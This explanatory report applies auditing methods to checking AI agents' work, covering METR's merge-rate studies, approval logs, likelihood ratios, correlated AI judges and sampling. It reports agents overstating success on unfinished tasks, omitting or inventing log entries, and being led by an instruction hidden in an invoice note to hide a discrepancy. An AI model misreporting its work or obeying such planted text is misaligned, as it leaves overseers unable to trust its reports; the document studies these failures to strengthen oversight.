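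### Passing tests without satisfying the maintainers

In August 2025 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's work passed the project developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes.

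Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Three did the main job correctly, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken the original developers. The reviewers were not the maintainers who decide which changes the projects accept, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

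METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on the number of cases and the choice of judges. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, on which a program grades each solution by running tests. Four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions written by AI agents using five models and 47 solutions that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

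The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions, even though all of them were already part of the project. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rate, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Some rejections were about style, but others were for solutions that broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

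The gap also changes estimates of how much work an agent can handle. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports METR's estimates of how long a task, in human working time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete half the time. The estimate is about 50 minutes when automated tests judge the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers do, although METR considers these estimates less stable than its main result.

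Several features of the study limit how well its results apply to agents in use. The agents had one attempt and couldn't revise their work after comments, as a human developer normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

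The 68% figure shows that more relevant evidence can be less reliable. A test suite gives the same result each time, but it checks less than whether a change should be accepted. A maintainer judges that directly, but would reject about a third of the changes that the project has already accepted. A code reviewer therefore has good reason to use both the tests and a person's judgment.

### Claims that records can settle

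Evidence can match a claim only if the claim is definite enough. To make it so, Zhao requires someone to fix four elements (policy, coverage, records and decision rule) before reading any records. Zhao's teaching example, which uses invented records, concerns a law firm or similar firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm says, "a person approves every external email."

Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the agent sent the email. One approval can cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

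The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. But three records kept by different systems can now settle it. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs the deliveries.

The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that the agent took at least one covered action that broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every covered action, and each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao applies this rule to five states of the evidence.

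| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which allow email to any address and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | An email that the gateway delivered four seconds after a person approved a grant for the same recipient and attachment | This email complied |
| C | An email that the gateway delivered after the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, with no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
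| D | An email with no grant named in the agent's log, and a grant log lost for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | An intact agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state A the auditor knows what the agent could have done in March but not what it did. In state C the confirmation that the firm might offer as proof of approval doesn't satisfy P-7, because the agent's own interface logged it and P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server. Even a valid grant wouldn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

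In State D, the grant may have existed and been lost with the server's log, so it would be an error to report a violation just because the record is missing. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

One bad email is enough to contradict the claim, but the auditor needs to account for every email to support it. The three separate records in state B agree about only one email, so the claim about March still needs the same match for all the others.

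### An untampered log can be incomplete

The agent's log in state E is signed, and each entry contains a hash of the one before it. This hash chain is meant to reveal tampering, because changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. The log passes every check. But the gateway recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain, or a person may have used the same account.

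An outside witness, as in the grading scale described earlier, would expose a rebuilt chain. This protects the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its contents, but not its completeness, because the chain stays intact even if the agent leaves an email out of the log.

An agent's own log can never support the claim that a person approved every email it sent, even if the log is signed and chained. Zhao proves this with two imagined histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the log is identical, so no rule that uses only the log can give the right answer in both. The only safe verdict is "undecidable". The same argument applies to any such log, because there is always a possible history with one more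 unapproved, unlogged email.

The proof assumes that the agent may omit actions from its log but never records one it didn't take. Researchers have caught agents inventing records, so this assumption is too generous. Without it, the agent's log is even weaker support, but one contradiction is also weaker, because only the log shows who sent the email in state C. The gateway can't show this, since people share the agent's email account.

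Zhao cites one experiment on the difference between integrity and completeness. Researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, and a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Because the researchers planted the cases, the result illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often real logs have gaps. Zhao hasn't tested the claim-checking method itself.

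The invoice agent's "All 2,000 reconciled" can be rewritten in the same form.

| Element | Entry for the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | An invoice is a mismatch if any price or quantity differs from the latest approved order; delivery charges don't count |
| Actions and period | All 2,000 invoices on the company's register when the job began |
| Records and writers | Invoices from the company's register (suppliers); orders (purchasing staff); posting history (accounting system) |
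| Decision rule | Contradicted by one mismatch without a correct posting; supported if every invoice either matches its order or has a correct posting; otherwise undecidable |

This version is about the state of the accounts, not whether the agent opened each invoice. If the 60 skipped invoices all match their orders, the rewritten claim may be supported even though the agent's statement was false. Outside the workspace, an invoice that the agent checked and found correct looks the same as one it never opened, since neither leads to a posting. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need the harness's record of the files the agent read.

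That may not matter for the accounts alone. It matters more if the reviewer is deciding whether to give the agent next month's invoices, because an agent that skipped 60 and was lucky will probably skip some again.

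## Combining evidence, and what a second agent's agreement is worth

Auditing standards rank evidence, but they don't specify how much a strong item should change an auditor's mind or how to combine several items. Probability theory offers a measure that does both. A reviewer can use it to see why an agent's final report ranks so low, and why a second agent that reads the work and agrees may add very little evidence.

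### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and has no bearing on it if the ratio is 1.

To apply the ratio, the reviewer states a belief as odds. If the reviewer thinks there is a 0.70 chance that the invoice agent finished all 2,000 invoices, the odds are 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

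The following figures are assumptions. The agent reports success 98% of the time if it has done every invoice and 70% of the time if it hasn't. The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.70 = 1.4, so the report raises the odds that the agent did every invoice to about 3.27 to 1, which moves the reviewer's probability from 0.70 to 0.77. The assumed 70% rate of false reports is not extreme, since the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested gave a misleading account in about four-fifths of their incomplete reviews.

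Now suppose that the accounting system also recorded in its posting history each time it compared an invoice with its order, and that the agent couldn't create these entries. A history with 2,000 comparisons would appear 99% of the time if the agent had finished, and perhaps 2% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio is 49.5, which by itself would raise the reviewer's probability that the agent had finished from 0.70 to about 0.99.

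The company's actual system records only corrections, so its history looks much the same whether or not the agent skipped invoices. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the reviewer's estimate would stay at about 0.70. The ratio depends on how relevant the evidence is as well as how reliable it is.

An admission of failure is much stronger evidence than a claim of success. On the same assumptions, the agent doesn't report success in 2% of finished jobs and 30% of unfinished ones, a ratio of 1 to 15. That would lower the reviewer's probability that the job is finished from 0.70 to 0.13. Agents' own checks follow a similar pattern. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. When their checks found an error, the error was real about 93% of the time on average, but many wrong results passed the checks.

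### Deriving the ranking

Most of the comparisons in the standards concern the second half of the ratio, the chance that the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. A manager acting alone can produce a false printout of a cash balance, but a letter straight from the bank will show a false balance only if the bank makes a mistake or someone there helps. Controls over a record and the auditor's direct access to it also remove ways for false evidence to reach the auditor.

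The PCAOB's condition that an outside source be "knowledgeable" also protects the first half. When someone like the shop's temporary employee answers from memory, the reply is less likely to match the ledger even if the ledger is correct, so a mismatch is weak evidence against the ledger.

With both probabilities for every item, an auditor could settle the conflicts that the standards leave open, such as a careful insider against a careless outsider. But auditors rarely know how often a particular supplier's statement is wrong. Reviewers of AI agents may be able to learn this more easily, because researchers can run the same model on thousands of tasks with known answers. In Advani's customer-service tests, the best model presented 13% of its failures as successes and the worst 79%. If each always claims success when it succeeds, the ratio for "task complete" is 7.7 for the best model and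 1.3 for the worst. A reviewer who gives the task a 0.70 probability of being complete would raise it to 0.95 if the best model made the claim and 0.75 if the worst did. These figures hold only if the reviewer's work resembles the tests.

### Formal methods in auditing, and what auditors do

Accounting researchers have proposed Bayesian calculations for audits since at least the 1970s. One difficulty is choosing the starting probability. An auditor with no information about a claim still has to pick a number, and 0.50 looks the same whether it comes from ignorance or from balanced evidence.

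Glenn Shafer and Rajendra Srivastava addressed this in *The Bayesian and Belief-Function Formalisms* (1990). A belief function lets the auditor divide support among "true", "false" and "either". An auditor might decide that the agent's report gives 0.15 support to "all done" and leave the other 0.85 uncommitted. This means that the report gives little reason to believe the job is finished, not that the job is 85% likely to be unfinished.

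A rule developed by the statistician Arthur Dempster combines such judgments. Suppose a supplier's reply gives 0.90 support to "not all done" and leaves 0.10 uncommitted. The product 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135 is direct contradiction, which the rule discards before rescaling the rest. The result is 0.88 for "not all done", 0.02 for "all done" and 0.10 uncommitted. The PCAOB requires the auditor to investigate inconsistent evidence, so an auditor shouldn't stop at that answer, because the rule removes the inconsistency only by arithmetic.

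Experiments on whether auditors discount unreliable sources have had mixed results. Joyce and Biddle's *Are Auditors' Judgments Sufficiently Regressive?* (1981) found that auditors often paid too little attention to a source's reliability, particularly when each auditor saw only one source. Hirst's *Auditors' Sensitivity to Source Reliability* (1994) found that auditors did respond to a source's competence and objectivity. The 1981 result suggests comparing an agent's report with another source before deciding how much to believe it.

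### Evidence that shares a cause

A reviewer may multiply the likelihood ratios of items of evidence only if the items are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. For example, if the agent did skip some invoices, learning that its report is wrong must not make it more likely that its log is wrong too.

The agent's report, log and check script aren't independent evidence if all three draw on the same results file. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 on its own, a reviewer who multiplied them would get 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 and raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.86. But if the three always agree, the correct figure is 0.77, the same as for one item alone. This is the arithmetic behind the PCAOB's rule that more evidence of the same type doesn't make up for poor quality. Dempster's rule for combining belief functions also assumes independent items, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

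The same reasoning applies to two checkers who look for faults. Suppose each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses are correlated, Ghanem and Al-Bander add a term:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, and 1 if the checkers have equal miss rates and always miss the same faults. The square root converts the correlation into a difference in probability. At ρ = 0.5 the term is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, so both checkers miss 12% of faults, three times the 4% expected if they were independent. An independent second checker would catch 80% of the faults the first missed, but this one catches only 40%.

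A related formula, from survey statistics, gives the number of independent opinions that a group of n correlated checkers is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of opinions is how many independent opinions would have an average that varies as much as the average of n correlated ones. As n grows, this number rises towards a limit of 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two opinions. At ρ = 0.5, no number of checkers is worth more than two independent ones.

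| Checkers | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The values of ρ in the table come from measurements. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The middle value in the table comes from AI models acting as judges.

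### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, and some take the majority verdict of a panel of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked a panel of nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had answers from 100 people, and Kohli treated the people's majority answer as correct.

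The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates, voting on items of the same difficulty, would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

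Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimity raised the odds that the panel's verdict was right by a factor of about 4 (from 0.72 ÷ 0.28 to 0.909 ÷ 0.091), a useful but small gain for nine opinions.

Using models from different companies barely helped. The correlation between two models from the same developer was about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, excluding one unstable method that made another result worse.

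Kohli tested models from 2024 and 2025 on classification, where many items are ambiguous even to people. The correlation may differ for newer models, or when models review code or reconcile invoices. But other tests found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on some questions the majority outvoted a model that had the correct answer.

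Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more often on wrong answers if they have the same developer or underlying architecture, and also if they are more accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on difficult science questions. Among the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%, depending on the pair. A company that wants a second opinion would therefore do better to measure how often particular models make the same errors than to rely on their brand names.

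### Why more reviewers may not help

Some faults may defeat every model of a given type. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a supplier that hides an instruction in a note on an invoice, telling any AI system not to report the discrepancy. If one agent obeys the instruction, other agents built on the same model may obey it too.

They model this with a method from reliability engineering, where redundant parts of a machine can fail from a common cause. Each reviewer misses 10% of faults. Everyone who shares the same components misses some of those faults, and each reviewer misses the rest independently. Adding reviewers reduces the independent misses almost to zero but does not reduce the common ones. When they fit the model to Kohli's result, rounded to two votes, the common faults come to 4.6% of all faults. Nine reviewers together would therefore miss about 4.6%, hardly fewer than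 the 4.9% that two would miss.

Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the data also fit a model in which faults vary smoothly in difficulty and none is impossible to catch. In that model, two reviewers together still miss 4.9%, but nine miss only 0.9%. Measurements of pairs can't distinguish the two models, so 4.6% is the highest floor the data allow, and nobody knows the real one. Even in the more favorable model, nine reviewers miss far more than nine independent reviewers would.

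Ghanem and Al-Bander's most striking figure also needs careful interpretation. They consider an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. For the two kinds of fault that leave a usable trace in those logs, the team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults the original agent missed.

The 5.9% is a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches the fault, multiplied by a 60% chance that the team reports it. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the 60%, and the 9.9% depends on their assumption that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's. With other plausible values, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They also left out any faults that the human team might find on its own, so the figure isn't an estimate of how well internal audit teams perform.

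A second check can make accepted work slightly worse. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices and gets 5 wrong. A second agent has the same blind spots, so it passes all 5, but it wrongly rejects 10 correct ones. The error rate among the accepted invoices rises from 5% to 5.6% (5 ÷ 90), and someone has to deal with the rejected ones.

### Agents that review other agents' code

Cuadron and Gupta tested reviewing directly by having ten models judge code written by agents, including cases in which a model judged its own work. For each wrong solution, they included a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, so a reviewer that approved or rejected everything would do no better than chance.

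Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Every model accepted a larger share of the correct solutions than of the wrong ones, but the gap was at most 15 percentage points.

These figures limit how much an approval can raise a user's confidence. A lenient reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.2, since the reviewer accepts at least 77% of wrong solutions and at most 15 points more of the correct ones (0.92 ÷ 0.77). A user who was 70% sure that the code worked would be at most 74% sure after the approval. A strict reviewer's approval could be somewhat stronger evidence, with a ratio of up to about 1.6, but the user would have to investigate many false rejections.

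The test was hard because the wrong solutions had already passed their authors' own tests. A reviewer usually wants a second opinion in the same situation, after an agent has declared its work finished.

### How auditors rely on other people's checking

Auditors also deal with checkers who aren't fully independent. Many companies employ internal auditors to test their records and controls. The internal auditors' work can reduce what the external auditor has to do, but they are still on the company's payroll.

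Under AS 2605, the US standard on internal auditors, the external auditor assesses the internal auditors' competence and objectivity separately. Competence includes their training and the quality of their files, while objectivity depends largely on whom they report to. The external auditor must also test some of their work by examining some of the same items or similar ones. When the risk is high or the question requires a lot of judgment, the external auditor can't rely on their work alone. ISA 610, the international standard, also requires the external auditor to assess whether the internal auditors work systematically and with quality controls, and to re-perform some of their work. Under both standards, the external auditor remains fully responsible for the opinion.

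The rules on specialists who work for the company, in Appendix A of AS 1105, require the auditor to check the basis for the specialist's conclusion. The auditor tests whether the company's data are accurate and complete, evaluates data from outside sources, and considers whether the assumptions are reasonable and the methods suitable. An excellent actuary can still calculate the wrong pension liability from an incomplete list of employees.

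A reviewer can put the same questions to a second agent that checked the invoices.

| What an auditor considers | What a reviewer could ask about the second agent |
|---|---|
| Competence | How many planted mismatches does it catch? |
| Who can influence the checker | Did the original agent start it or write its instructions? |
| Data | Did it read the original invoices or text that the original agent extracted? |
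| Methods and assumptions | Which differences did it count as mismatches? |
| Results when repeated | Do a few of the invoices it passed match their orders? |

The question about data may matter most. If the original agent misread $180 on a scan as $130 and saved the wrong figure, a second agent that reads the saved text will compare the figures correctly and reach the same wrong answer.

Auditors now have to settle such questions about their own AI tools. IAASB (2026) reported in February, after discussions with firms and regulators, that firms found it hard to judge whether a tool was fit for its purpose and to supervise and review work done with it. On November 11, the IAASB published the first of four guides on AI-enabled tools, according to ISCA, an accountancy body in Singapore. The guide defines such tools, describes their life cycle, and explains how a firm and an audit team should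 assess the risks of using them. The four guides are not binding and add no requirements to the quality management standards, according to IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. The guide closest to the reviewer's problem, on using and overseeing tools during an audit, is due in April or May 2027.

Guidance from Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, covers generative AI, including agents. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* notes that the guidance leaves the human auditor accountable for the result, as the auditing standards already did. An auditor may therefore use an AI tool's finding as evidence but can't shift the blame to the tool.

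### When a second agent does help

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give the best evidence that a second agent can help. They preregistered their main hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small programs from written specifications: one for storing documents and taking payments, one for booking rooms, and one for lending equipment. It also wrote tests for its own code. A separate copy of the model, which had seen none of the first copy's conversation, wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more.

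All the programs turned out to be correct, so Sion and April measured the tests by running them on versions of the programs with 46 planted faults. The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults, averaged over five runs, and the separate copy's detected 95.4%. The separate copy did better on 11 faults, worse on 1, and the same on the other 34. On the equipment program, both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults.

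The extra faults mostly concerned details that the builder had handled correctly but not tested. For instance, when a user retries a payment, the program must not charge twice, even if the user has logged out and back in. The builder's code did this, but its tests never checked the case where the user logs in again.

A verifier from another company, GPT-5.5, also detected 85.1% of the faults, no better than the builder's own tests. A fresh start and a different source of information did help in this study. Because the study compared only one pair of models, it can't separate the effect of switching companies from the effect of the verifier's ability.

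This doesn't contradict Cuadron and Gupta's result, because the two studies used different kinds of faults. Sion and April planted faults in programs whose author had understood the task, so a verifier with the same understanding could detect them. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had to find mistakes that agents had made themselves. If a model misreads a request, another copy of it may misread it in the same way. A second agent is therefore likely to be more useful for finding gaps in the evidence than for finding errors of interpretation.

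It can also raise false alarms. When Sion and April used the separate copy's tests to decide whether to release each program, the tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Most of the blocks came from a fault in the researchers' software, which ran some tests wrongly. After they fixed that, the tests still blocked 8 of 15. Fewer than 1% of the tests were wrong, but one wrong test was enough to block a program.

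False alarms may do little harm if an agent handles them. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly told agents that correct work had failed, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the work correct. Across 20 requests, wrongly rejecting one correct result in ten lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points. Wrongly rejecting half of the correct results removed most of the benefit of checking.

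For the invoice job, the reviewer could start the second agent separately and give it the company's register, the original invoices, the orders and the definition of a mismatch, but not the first agent's log or explanation. It should return a list of mismatched invoice numbers with the billed and ordered prices for each. The reviewer can then open invoice 1,204 and see whether the supplier charged $48 for something the company ordered at $45. How alike the two agents are no longer matters for that mismatch, because the evidence is the invoice and the order, but an empty list is still only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

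An ordinary program with no AI model may do better on the parts of the job that follow fixed rules. A script that compares two columns of prices can't obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's note. Ghanem and Al-Bander give checks like this their highest grade of technical independence, provided they don't share a data source with the agent. A script that reads prices through the agent's faulty connection will repeat the same errors. The person who writes the script may also misunderstand what counts as a mismatch in the same way as the person who instructed the agent, and the script will then apply that mistake to all 2,000 invoices.

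## How much to check: audit risk and sampling

A reviewer who has good records and the right starting point still has to decide how many invoices to check. Auditors base this decision on how much risk they will accept, how large an error must be to matter, and what a random sample can show.

### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives the wrong opinion on financial statements that contain a material misstatement. PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides it into three parts:

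- Inherent risk is how likely an assertion is to contain a material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls.
- Control risk is the risk that the controls won't prevent or catch that misstatement in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests won't find it.

Auditors usually multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a material misstatement in a company's inventory figure at 0.8 before any controls, and thinks the controls would miss half of such misstatements. To keep audit risk at 5%, the auditor needs tests that would miss no more than one in eight:

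0.05 = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125

The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but can't change them, because both depend on the company. The auditor can lower detection risk by testing more items or using better tests. If the company had no working controls, control risk would be 1 and detection risk would have to fall to 0.0625.

In 100 audits like this one, the controls would leave 40 sets of statements materially wrong (0.8 × 0.5), and the auditor would miss 5 of them. If the auditor also approved the 60 sound sets, 5 of 65 approvals would be mistaken. The chance that an approved set is wrong would then be 7.7%, not 5%. A reviewer deciding how far to trust accepted work needs the higher figure.

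For the invoice job, inherent risk is the chance that the agent's work contains a serious error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the error gets past automatic safeguards, such as a rule in the accounting system against posting the same correction twice. Detection risk is the chance that the reviewer's checks miss it.

### Weaknesses of the model

The PCAOB includes the model in an appendix to AS 2315 but warns that it is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every factor. The model's inputs are judgments, including the 0.8, because nobody has counted how often this company's inventory figure is wrong. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* notes that SAS 145, a newer US standard on assessing risk, still treats the risk of material misstatement as inherent risk times control risk.

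Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent. Suppose half of an agent's jobs use clean electronic invoices and half use poor scans, and every risk is higher with the scans. The figures below are invented, but each factor has the same average as in the inventory example.

| Type of job | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean invoices | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
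| Poor scans | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Average of the two | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 |

A reviewer who multiplied the averages would expect an audit risk of 5%, but the actual risk is 8.3%, nearly all of it from the scans. This kind of dependence is likely when an agent writes its own checks, because those checks are weakest in the jobs where errors are most likely.

### Materiality

Before planning tests, the auditor has to decide how large an error must be to matter. PCAOB's *AS 2105* cites the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information". The auditor turns this test into a specific amount of money, considering the company's earnings and other circumstances.

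The auditor also sets a lower limit, called tolerable misstatement, for each account, because errors that are each too small to matter can add up to a large one, and the auditor won't find them all. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the guide for audits of US federal agencies, uses the term "performance materiality" for the portion of materiality that the auditor allocates to individual line items.

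Suppose the 2,000 invoices total $4,000,000, and the people who use the accounts say that errors totaling $160,000 would change their decisions. The reviewer could then set the tolerable error for matching prices at $120,000, to leave room for errors in parts of the job that the reviewer tests less thoroughly or not at all.

Some errors matter even when they are small. A $300 overpayment to a supplier owned by an employee's husband could be a sign of fraud. The PCAOB requires auditors to watch for such errors but accepts that it usually isn't practical to design tests for misstatements that are material only because of their nature.

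This gap is larger when a reviewer applies the model to an agent, because much of the harm an agent can do has no dollar value in the accounts. If the agent emails the company's price list to a supplier, no invoice will be wrong. The reviewer would do better to list such actions before the job starts, then search the agent's complete command record for them.

### Three ways to choose what to test

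In AS 1105, the PCAOB gives auditors three ways to select items for testing, which they can combine. The auditor can test every item, which makes sense when there are only a few large items, when other tests don't cover a serious risk well enough, or when a computer can apply the procedure to everything. The auditor can select specific items, such as every invoice above a certain amount, or those that look unusual or come from a supplier with a history of errors. Or the auditor can test a sample to draw a conclusion about all the items.

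The auditor can't project results from specific items to the rest of the population. If a reviewer checks the 40 largest of 2,000 invoices and finds 4 errors, the error rate among those 40 is 10%, but the rate among the other 1,960 could be 1% or 30%. Large invoices may have more lines to get wrong, or the agent may have taken more care over them. To support a conclusion about all 2,000, the reviewer has to give every invoice a chance of selection, as required by the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), the British edition of the international sampling standard.

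Auditors often test all the largest items and sample the rest. They apply the sample results only to the rest, and add the errors found among the largest items separately.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is a good example of an audit of specific items. SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 software problems that METR used when it asked maintainers to judge agents' code. By February 2026 progress on it had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the remaining failures.

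OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue that an engineer flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). One problem's tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

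OpenAI had chosen these problems because a model often failed them, and a faulty test is one reason for a model to fail. The rate among the other 362 problems is therefore probably lower, but the audit doesn't measure it. The audit found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. If every unreviewed problem were faulty too, the total would be 444, or 88.8%. That is very unlikely, but the reviewed problems alone can't rule it out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls limits of this kind identification bounds, and distinguishes them from the margin of error around a random sample.

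The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless reported that "at least 59.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks are flawed". That would be 297 tasks, more than three times as many as the engineers found.

The unreviewed problems may also have different faults. Tests that are too strict make models fail, so they are likely to turn up among the failures, while tests that are too lax let wrong solutions pass and are more likely to be among the problems that models usually solve. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only the invoices that an agent marked as doubtful will miss the errors that the agent didn't notice.

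### What a random sample can show

Suppose that 3% of the 2,000 invoices have a wrong result in the accounts, and that the reviewer will recognize a wrong result when checking one. This is worse than the situation in the running example, where the agent left 3% unopened but most of those may match their orders anyway. If a share p of the items is bad, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is:

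P(no bad items found) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% of invoices are bad, the chance that 25 random checks find none is 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47, so the reviewer would see a perfect sample almost half the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad invoice, the reviewer needs 99 checks, the smallest n for which 0.97ⁿ is below 0.05.

The formula treats each check as a fresh draw from a very large population. A reviewer who never checks the same invoice twice needs 96 checks for 2,000 invoices and 99 for 200,000. The PCAOB notes that population size has almost no effect on sample size unless the population is very small, though people often expect a good sample to be a fixed percentage of the whole.

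The reviewer doesn't know the real error rate, so the more useful calculation starts from the sample. After n checks and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the real rate were above this bound, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. If the sample contains one error, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which is roughly 4.7 ÷ n for large samples.

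| Random checks | Upper bound after no errors | Upper bound after one error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 99 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The second row matches an example in the PCAOB's AS 2315. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control may accept the control after finding no failures in 60 items, but two or more failures may be too many. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.7%, so on this calculation an auditor who needs 95% confidence would have to do more work.

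*AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports samples like these for agents that search for studies of human-AI collaboration, decide which ones qualify and extract their results. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each step, and an audit agent drew its own random samples of 30. The audit agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data. Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but up to 9.5% of all the papers could still contain one. That figure assumes that the audit agent would have noticed an error, which is doubtful if it tends to misread the same tables as the agents it checks.

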